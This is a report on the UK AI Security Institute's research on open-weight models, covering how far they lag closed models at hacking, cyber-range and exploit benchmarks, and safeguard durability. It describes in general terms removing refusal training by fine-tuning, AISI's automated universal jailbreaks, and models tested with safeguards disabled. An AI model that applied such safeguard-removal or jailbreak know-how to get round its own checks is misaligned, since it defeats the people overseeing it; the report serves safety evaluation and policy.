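# The UK AI Security Institute's research on open-weight models: capability tests, safeguard removal and training-data filtering

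## What open-weight models are and what the institute studies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and works on ways to make them safer. Part of its research concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 are closed-weight models, which means that the developers keep the parameters and everyone else uses the models through the developer's service.

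### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers, and a large model has many billions of them. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and puts those lists through a long series of multiplications and additions using the weights, which stay fixed. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The program that does this arithmetic is fairly short and differs little between models, so nearly everything that makes a model good or bad at a task is in the weights.

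A model's weights start out random, and training sets them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training program feeds the model text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, so a probability of one half gives an error of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. After trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, the model can write grammatical prose and working code. It has also learned whatever the text contained about pathogens or breaking into computers.

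Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions. They also use it for refusal training, which uses examples of refusals to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning on examples of complying with such requests works equally well to make refusals rarer, and anyone who has the weights can do either kind of training.

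A developer publishes a model's weights by putting the files that contain them on a website. The developer does not have to publish the training data or training code, so "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". A model can start closed and become open later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by NIST, the American standards agency. Not all open-weight models produce ordinary text. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) covers models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein sequences. Developers typically release these models with open weights. The models are smaller than the leading language models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify.

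### Safeguards in the model and around it

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Refusal training and pretraining data filtering both build safeguards into the model's weights. In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining so that the model never learns from them.

Other safeguards are part of the service through which people use the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check each request with an input filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous subjects, and each answer with an output filter before the user sees it. It can also monitor traffic for patterns that appear only across several conversations, and ban users.

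A test in autumn 2026 helped distinguish the effects of these layers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, examined several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, all with the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that ran without the biological filters, with only its trained-in refusals. This variant rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, while the variants with full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests even without the filters. The model went on sale on 17 November.

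### What publication changes

Suppose nobody had noticed that gap until a month after release. With a closed-weight model, the damage might be small, because the filters around the model would still catch most harmful requests. OpenAI could then fine-tune a corrected version and load it onto its servers, which would switch every user to it, even those who preferred the old one. In the meantime, the company could tighten the filters on biology or restrict the subject to customers whose identity it had checked. It could also search the logs for people who had exploited the gap and close their accounts. If these measures weren't enough, it could withdraw the model.

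Closed services do change after launch, without users having to install anything. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports on a project that periodically tests many models on the same biology prompts. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

If the developer had published the weights, it could do almost none of this. Someone who runs the model on a private machine can leave out the developer's filters, and the developer has no logs to search or accounts to close. It can still publish a corrected version, and conscientious users will switch to it, but a person who was exploiting the gap will keep the old file. Even in the new version, the correction may not hold, because a user with the weights can often undo refusal training by fine-tuning.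 This is a form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity to bring out behaviour that its developer suppressed. Tamper resistance is the amount of tampering that a safeguard withstands before the behaviour returns.

The developer can also take the files down. AISI acknowledges in its August 2025 post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, that halting downloads can slow a model's spread and that releasing a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. But neither step removes the copies people already have. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the institute calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when the model has dangerous capabilities.

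A permanent fault is a small problem in a model that can do little harm, so the case for worrying about irreversibility gets stronger only as published models become more capable. Closed weights don't guarantee safety either. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safeguards across many different requests, and it worked against the best-defended systems. But a closed-weight developer can respond to such a discovery. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, goes further and argues that suppressing knowledge after training is "only even plausibly effective" where users must go through an interface that the developer monitors. On that view, a developer who plans to publish weights has to build in protection much earlier, by limiting what the model learns.

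### The benefits of open weights

The institute recognises that open weights have benefits. A user can host an open-weight model privately, without sending data back to the developer, which matters to a hospital or a bank. The user can also adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for computing. AISI's July post also mentions stability, since a provider cannot change or retire a model that is already in use. This permanence makes a faulty release impossible to repair, but it helps anyone who has built a product on the model and does not want its behaviour to change suddenly.

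Some safety research requires access to a model's weights because it involves examining or altering the model's internal activity, which can't be done by asking the model questions alone. The institute's Model Transparency team does this kind of research. The August 2025 post adds that open-weight models let many more people test for flaws, and that they reduce market concentration. A firm that can download a capable model depends less on the few companies that sell access to one.

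Neither post measures these benefits, apart from a comparison of running costs in the July one. The institute's experiments nearly all study risk, so they provide more evidence about the harm a release might do than about what the public would lose if a developer held a model back. A developer also can't easily keep the benefits while removing the risk, because adapting a model to read medical records requires the same access to its files as stripping out its refusals.

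### The institute and its powers

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that government needed such a body mainly because developers' own safety research followed no common standard and because only governments could test for dangers to national security, which requires very sensitive knowledge. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that commenters on the institute's LinkedIn page complained that "security" covers less than "safety" does. The open-weight research fits the new name, since most of it concerns hacking and biological weapons.

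The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for most of its life. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide that department's functions among others and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The AISI page on the government's website now lists it under the Cabinet Office, but in October 2026 the institute's own home page still named the old department. According to that home page, the institute has over 100 technical staff.

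The institute is a research organisation without a regulator's powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. Its access to unreleased models depends on goodwill. That access was interrupted in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed 17 days later.

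The institute also cannot block a release. In a speech in October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, appealed to developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which carried the speech, promised legislation "wherever necessary". The government's concrete plans were only to explore strengthening parts of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that it protects essential services such as hospitals from AI-related risks, and to look at how to identify and report near misses.

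The institute needs the developer's consent to test a closed-weight model before release, and the developer can still act on the results. Once a model's weights are public, the institute can test it without anyone's consent, but its findings cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. The institute can still use the findings to warn people who defend computer networks or to inform the next decision about a release.

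### The research and its publications

The institute measures the lag between the release of a closed-weight model and the release of the first open-weight model that performs comparably. In July 2026 it estimated the lag at four to seven months for hacking ability. This gives defenders time to prepare for abilities that will soon be available without a developer's controls. The institute also studies how easily safeguards can be removed from a downloaded model, and whether the effects of filtering pretraining data last longer than the safeguards developers add later.

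The best-known study of filtering, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), was a collaboration between EleutherAI, the institute and the University of Oxford. Seven of its ten authors listed the institute as an affiliation, two of them alongside Oxford, but the findings are those of the collaboration and not an official assessment by the institute. The institute also assessed Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST.

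The institute's main publications on open-weight models from August 2025 to December 2026, including joint work, are:

- **8 August 2025:** *Deep Ignorance*, the joint paper on filtering pretraining data, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.
- **29 August 2025:** *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview of methods and open problems.
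- **December 2025:** AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a general review of two years of model testing that also compares open and closed models.
- **July 2026:** *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the first public analysis of the lag in hacking ability.
- **23 July 2026:** *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the joint British and American test.
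- **26 October 2026:** Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, with an accompanying post.
- **26 October 2026:** AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), a related study of tools whose developers publish only partial information.
- **8 December 2026:** AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a test on new simulated networks.

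## How the institute measures the lag in hacking ability

Measuring the lag requires giving open-weight and closed-weight models the same tasks under the same conditions, and judging which scores count as comparable. For its July 2026 study, AISI tested two open-weight models from Chinese companies: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released about two months earlier. Each looked like a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

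The institute first gave both models a large set of cyber tasks, each testing one hacking skill. It then tested them on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model attempts a many-step attack by itself.

### The narrow cyber tasks

A narrow cyber task is a self-contained puzzle in the capture-the-flag format used by security professionals. The task's designer hides a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed computer system, and the player has to exploit the flaw to retrieve it. Grading only requires checking whether the submitted string matches the flag. The institute's tasks cover cryptography, attacks on websites, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

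A model attempts these tasks as an agent. A small program called a scaffold runs the commands that the model writes and returns the output, and the model then chooses its next command. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by institute staff, describes the setup used in the institute's tests up to April 2026. The model was told whether it had solved the task but got no hints about partial progress. When the record of its earlier work grew too long, the model replaced part of it with a summary.

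For the July study the institute used 70 tasks, which it had graded by the experience a person would typically need to solve them.

| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

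Each model attempted each of the 70 tasks five times, and its score was its average success rate. Because 43 of the tasks are in the two easier levels, the score mostly reflects work that someone with at most a few years' experience could do. Only eight tasks are at the expert level, so the difference between always solving and always failing one of them changes a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

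The institute deliberately set a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains that a fixed limit keeps new results comparable with old ones, and that without it the newest models solve nearly every task, which leaves no differences to measure. The institute also used only 70 of the 96 tasks in its full suite, to allow comparison with earlier models.

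A low token limit could still distort the lag. In March 2026 the institute and Irregular, an AI security company, tested models with far more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that at 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably solve tasks that take a human expert about 40 minutes, and at 50 million it could solve tasks that take about four hours.

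A test capped at 2.5 million tokens would understate the lag if closed-weight models made better use of larger budgets than the open-weight models that seem to match them. The institute checked for this by running all 96 tasks at 50 million tokens per task, and the same closed-weight models were the nearest matches. This is good evidence that the low limit did not create the result on narrow tasks. The check also roughly follows McFadyen and colleagues' recommendation to compare models at equal budgets across a wide range of budgets.

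### From scores to months

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the narrow tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the strongest closed-weight models at hacking when they came out in February 2026. The lag, from February to June, is four months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months.

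The lag for DeepSeek's V4-Pro is less certain. AISI judged the model comparable to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which makes the lag five months. Clark places it somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. Both descriptions can be right if "comparable" allows for a small shortfall. But if an open-weight model has to equal or beat a closed-weight one to count as having caught up, V4-Pro had not caught up with Opus 4.5, and its lag could be as long as eight months. The institute published no numerical threshold for comparable performance, so readers can't tell how large a shortfall it allows.

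### The range called "The Last Ones"

Even an expert-level puzzle tests a skill in isolation, but an attack on a company requires getting through a series of obstacles on many machines. To test this, the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers spread over four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

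The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to McFadyen and colleagues, this requires it to survey the network, exploit flaws, steal login credentials, move from one machine to another and reverse-engineer software. Each step depends on the one before, so a model that gets stuck on one makes no further progress, even if it could have completed the later ones.

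The institute generally gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, then plotted the average number of completed steps against the tokens used. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in an earlier round of tests, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed-weight model released just under seven months earlier.

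V4-Pro did much worse. It ranked below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

| Open-weight model | Test | Nearest closed-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
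| V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 months |
| V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | None given; below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

The headline estimate of four to seven months therefore comes from GLM-5.2 alone. The narrow tasks give the lower figure and the range gives the upper one. The institute attributes the estimate to both models in its opening summary, but V4-Pro fits it only on the narrow tasks. Using the best open-weight model makes sense for judging the threat, because an attacker who can download any of them will presumably pick the strongest. But models of V4-Pro's standard are a good deal further behind, at least for long attacks, so the estimate doesn't describe open-weight models in general.

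The institute measured how old a closed-weight model had to be for GLM-5.2 to match it, not how far GLM-5.2 was behind the best closed-weight model. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could get almost to the end of "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GLM-5.2 was far behind both.

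### How much weight the range can bear

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges, though results on the others were broadly consistent with those on "The Last Ones", which strengthens the evidence somewhat. The steps also don't all take the same amount of work. TechInformed, reporting on a later test with the same range, notes that the later checkpoints require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps out of 32 is therefore less than a third of the work, and the gap between it and Opus 4.6's 16 may be larger than the step counts suggest.

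It is also unclear why GLM-5.2 stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for one particular step, or it may have had the skill but failed to keep a long plan going, for example by losing track of what it had already tried. The curves look the same in both cases, and the institute does not choose between them. Clark leans towards a general weakness, suggesting that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed-weight ones. That is possible, but V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are only two models, and a single missing skill would explain GLM-5.2's stall just as well.

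If a model stops because it lacks one skill, someone could perhaps supply that skill with a better tool or some fine-tuning, and the model might then go several steps further. A general difficulty with long tasks would probably be harder for an outsider to fix.

The ranges are easier to attack than well-defended networks. They have no security staff or defensive software, and models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. After its April tests, AISI concluded that it could not say whether even the best model would succeed against a well-defended system. The lack of defences limits what the results show about danger more than what they show about the lag, because open and closed models both faced undefended networks. If open-weight models are clumsier and easier to detect, a defended range would show a longer lag, but the July tests can't show whether they are.

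The measured lag may also be too long because the institute did little to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, and it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. In an experiment described in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, including its instructions and tools. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% of the tokens to reach a 25% success rate. A determined user could do similar work on an open-weight model and could also fine-tune it.

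### Earlier estimates

The institute says the lag has narrowed from the six to ten months it found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It has not published the individual results, so outsiders cannot see which models it compared or how the lag varied between tests.

The evidence that the lag is shrinking is stronger for the narrow tasks than for the range. The lags of four and five months on the narrow tasks are both below the earlier band of six to ten months. On the range, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months falls within that band, and V4-Pro's may well do so too. If long attacks are the better test of danger, the July study is weaker evidence that open-weight models are catching up.

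The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, seven months before the July study, had estimated a lag of four to eight months. That estimate concerned general ability, not hacking specifically, and used other organisations' data. For the lower end, AISI used the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which then combined eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and multilingual ability. The higher end came from METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to half. METR's tasks include some hacking but also software engineering, machine learning and reasoning.

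The December method also measured the lag in the opposite direction, from each leading closed-weight model forward to the first open-weight model that equalled or beat its score. In the July study, the institute started from an open-weight model and looked back for the closest closed-weight match. The two methods should give the same lag when the open-weight model is the first to reach that level and "comparable" means equal or better. When the match is only approximate, as with V4-Pro and Opus 4.5, looking back gives a shorter lag.

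With either method, the institute can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. On the December charts, it marked the closed-weight models that no open-weight model had yet matched, but it could not calculate a lag for them. If a few of them proved very hard to match, their long lags would become known only later. The longest completed lags on those charts were 18.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 21.5 months on METR's tasks, compared with current estimates of about four and eight months.

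The lag estimates based on the Artificial Analysis index and on METR's measure differed by a factor of two, and AISI suggested two explanations. Developers who are behind may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, which would raise their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. Or open-weight models may struggle more with long tasks, which would lower their scores on METR's measure. The July results show a similar pattern in hacking, where the lag was shorter on short puzzles than on a 20-hour attack. This fits the second explanation better, because AISI keeps its cyber tasks private and developers can't easily tune a model for them. CAISI separately assessed GLM-5.2 and put its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, and this suggests a lag in the same range.

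### What the attempts cost

GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were both cheaper to run than the closed-weight models they matched, V4-Pro by a much wider margin. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The institute also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

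These figures use the developers' advertised prices. The institute ran the open-weight models through other companies' services, so real costs could be higher or lower. It also doesn't state the token limit behind the per-task figures, which look too high for attempts of 2.5 million tokens. At the range's rate of 85 cents per million tokens, $15.17 would buy about 18 million. The figures fit runs with the 50-million-token limit better, since the institute had reported in March that those cost around $10 on average.

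The cost of a success matters more to an attacker than the cost of an attempt. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On tasks that both models always solve, this equals the cost of a single attempt, so the comparison is fair, and V4-Pro did the same work as Opus 4.5 for about a forty-fifth of the price. The comparison means much less on the range. V4-Pro could make about 71 runs for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, but if a model keeps getting stuck early in the chain, extra runs will help it complete the attack only if its failures are partly due to chance.

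V4-Pro, the weaker open-weight model, saves the most money. GLM-5.2, which accounts for the short lag, cost somewhat more than half as much as Opus on the range and about 40% as much on the narrow tasks. That saving is useful but would hardly change what a well-funded attacker can do. V4-Pro's price matters more for attacks made up of many small, easy jobs, such as testing thousands of websites for a known kind of flaw.

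### Why the lag counts as preparation time

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed-weight model reaches a new level of hacking ability, defenders can use it to look for flaws in their own software and fix them. Some months later, when an open-weight model reaches the same level, attackers can use it without anyone monitoring them, but they can't exploit flaws that have already been fixed.

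How much protection the lag provides depends on how people use it. A small firm may lack access to the best closed-weight model, or staff with the time to use it. Even if someone else finds a flaw and publishes a fix, the firm still has to install it. The institute's advice therefore includes many measures that don't require advanced AI. It points to guidance from the government's National Cyber Security Centre, which encourages organisations to invest in both basic security and defences that use AI. In its April post, AISI listed basics such as installing security updates regularly, controlling access and keeping thorough logs.

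Before an open-weight model catches up, attackers can still try to get past a closed-weight model's safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. An attacker who jailbreaks a monitored service may lose the account or leave evidence behind. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use it without those risks.

Another limitation is that the institute can measure a lag only after it has ended. When it reported in July that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so the time to prepare for that level of ability was over. The estimate helps defenders only if the next lag resembles the last one, and in summer 2026 there was a particular reason to doubt that it would.

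### The April 2026 jump

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest advances in hacking ability that the institute had seen. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. A later version finished in six of ten and was also the first to complete the institute's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack involving industrial control systems. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

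AISI warned against adding four to seven months to April to predict that open-weight models would reach this level between August and November 2026. It wrote that its result was "not predictive" of whether they would replicate the jump. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had caught up only with closed-weight models released by February, before the jump. No open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so the lag at their level of ability was still unknown.

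The institute estimates the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend had continued, a model four months behind the best would handle tasks a little more than half as long, and one seven months behind would handle tasks a little more than a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, so open-weight developers would have to make up a larger difference in ability than before to match them in the same number of months.

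Whether open-weight models could keep up depended on factors that the hacking tests do not measure. AISI had listed several in December 2025: how much computing power and data the leading models require, whether developers of open-weight models can get enough computing power, and whether they keep publishing their weights. A jump that came mainly from a much larger training run might take competitors longer than usual to copy, but the lag might not grow if the jump came from a technique that others could work out quickly. In May the institute said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

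The jump also made the next lag harder to measure. Even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, according to AISI. An open-weight model that scored as high would look comparable to every closed-weight model with similar scores, including newer and much better ones, so the measured lag would be too short. The institute was already building harder ranges with active defences. After testing newer models on three ranges with stronger security, AISI wrote in December 2026 that the gap "has broadly held".

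## Later tests of Kimi models and other estimates of the lag

The institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights. This was the first chance to see whether open-weight models could follow the April jump.

### Kimi K3 and ExploitBench

The assessment relied heavily on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University made up of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model gets a copy of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit (code that uses the flaw in an attack) it can.

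A grading program then checks for 16 milestones. The easy ones include reaching the faulty code and crashing V8. Harder ones include reading and writing memory at will, or redirecting the program's instructions. The hardest is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. A model's score is the percentage of available milestones it reaches across all 41 vulnerabilities.

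Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, which the assessment did not name. The gap was greatest at the top of the scale. NIST reports that Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The milestones Kimi K3 reached, about a third of the total, were therefore all below that level. A skilled attacker might be able to complete an attack from there, but a novice would be left with a crash or a partial exploit.

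Kimi K3 came closer on "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine averaged about 15 steps. Four closed-weight models had already completed the attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

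The two agencies called the results preliminary because they had run only a small selection of tests, which they attributed to how Kimi K3 was hosted. NIST doesn't elaborate, but the weights were still unpublished, so the testers presumably couldn't run the model on their own servers, as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2. CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models, which drew on more tasks in more areas of hacking.

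The method of the July study puts Kimi K3 about five months behind the leading models. Its 17 steps are close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged in the institute's earlier tests, and well short of the 22 for Mythos Preview, from April. The ExploitBench results suggest a similar lag. CAISI had put GLM-5.2's hacking ability at the level of Opus 4.6, and Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but scored less than the 40.7% that CAISI had recorded for GPT-5.5, also from April. This comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored three points lower in CAISI's earlier run than in the joint one. The agencies described Kimi K3 as "significantly below" the leading models, which is compatible with a lag of about five months. A model could be that far behind and have less than half the leaders' score, because the leaders had improved so much in that time.

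The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general benchmarks than on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain little about exploits. The joint assessment tested the American models with the safeguards around them switched off, which revealed abilities that other developers could hardly reach through distillation. The explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about how Moonshot trained the model.

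If it is right, the protection did not last long across the industry. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits without human help. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in how dangerous its rivals' models look. In September, CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

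### Kimi K3.1 Pro on three better-defended networks

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on the promised day.

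On 8 December, AISI published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. It found that the two performed comparably, which made Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model at that level. The details that follow come from a press account, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

Both models used the same scaffold, with the hacking tools that come with the Kali Linux operating system and no internet connection. The institute tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. It tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through an online service, as Moonshot had released it, and the model refused none of the tasks.

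| Range | Starting point and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside the network. Antivirus on every machine, weaker login methods disabled, network traffic signed | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, without credentials, facing one deliberately vulnerable website. Machines patched, accounts given fewer privileges | Finished 1 of 10 | Never finished; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
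| Zero Energy | No planted attack path, and a security review to confirm that there was no known way in | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro finished slightly more often than Mythos 5, but the samples are too small to rank the two. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for Kimi, with three successes in ten attempts, and about 3% to 56% for Mythos, with two. The average number of steps is better evidence that the models are close, because it also reflects the failed attempts. The Zero Energy result is also uncertain, since a model with a 15% chance of breaking in on each attempt would still fail twelve times in a row about one time in seven.

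Each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost around $42, with a limit of 200 million tokens per attempt. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If these cost about as much as successful ones, each success would cost $140 on Doing Life, where three in ten attempts succeeded, and $420 on the advanced version, where one in ten did. Failed runs may well cost more, because a stuck model can keep going until it reaches the token limit. Even several times these amounts would be small compared with what a criminal might make from a company's data.

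The new ranges partly address the objection that "The Last Ones" was undefended. Antivirus did not stop either model, and there is no sign that the added defences hindered the open-weight model more than the closed one. But the ranges still had no security staff, no response to a break-in and no penalty for setting off alarms. Both Doing Life networks contained a planted attack path, and none of the three included cloud services, which many companies depend on. The institute also didn't test Kimi K3.1 Pro on developing exploits, the area where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind. The finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 therefore applies only to attacks on networks of this kind.

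The best closed-weight models were well ahead on Zero Energy, a network on which an open-weight model available in November failed twelve times. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error gave the Astra models more initial access than AISI had intended, so their results may slightly overstate their ability.

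### Counting the months

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a date inferred from information from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 136 days later, a lag of four and a half months. Its weights were published on 4 November, 148 days, or nearly five months, after Mythos 5 was released.

The November date is better for judging misuse, because until then Moonshot still had the controls of a closed-weight developer and could have decided not to publish the weights. The October date is more useful for comparing how quickly companies develop models, because Moonshot already had the ability by then. The two dates are only twelve days apart, but the choice between them would matter a great deal for a developer that sold a model for six months before publishing its weights.

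The choice of closed-weight model affects the result more. The institute used Mythos 5 to represent the closed-weight frontier of June 2026, but Epoch AI described it as only a modest improvement in hacking benchmarks over Mythos Preview, which dates from April. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, which is hard to rule out with ten attempts per model, closed-weight models had reached this level by April and the lag is between six and seven months. Either figure falls within the July estimate of four to seven months.

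### How a steady lag brings a sharp rise

In July the institute declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. By November an open-weight model had matched a closed-weight model released after that jump, with roughly the usual delay.

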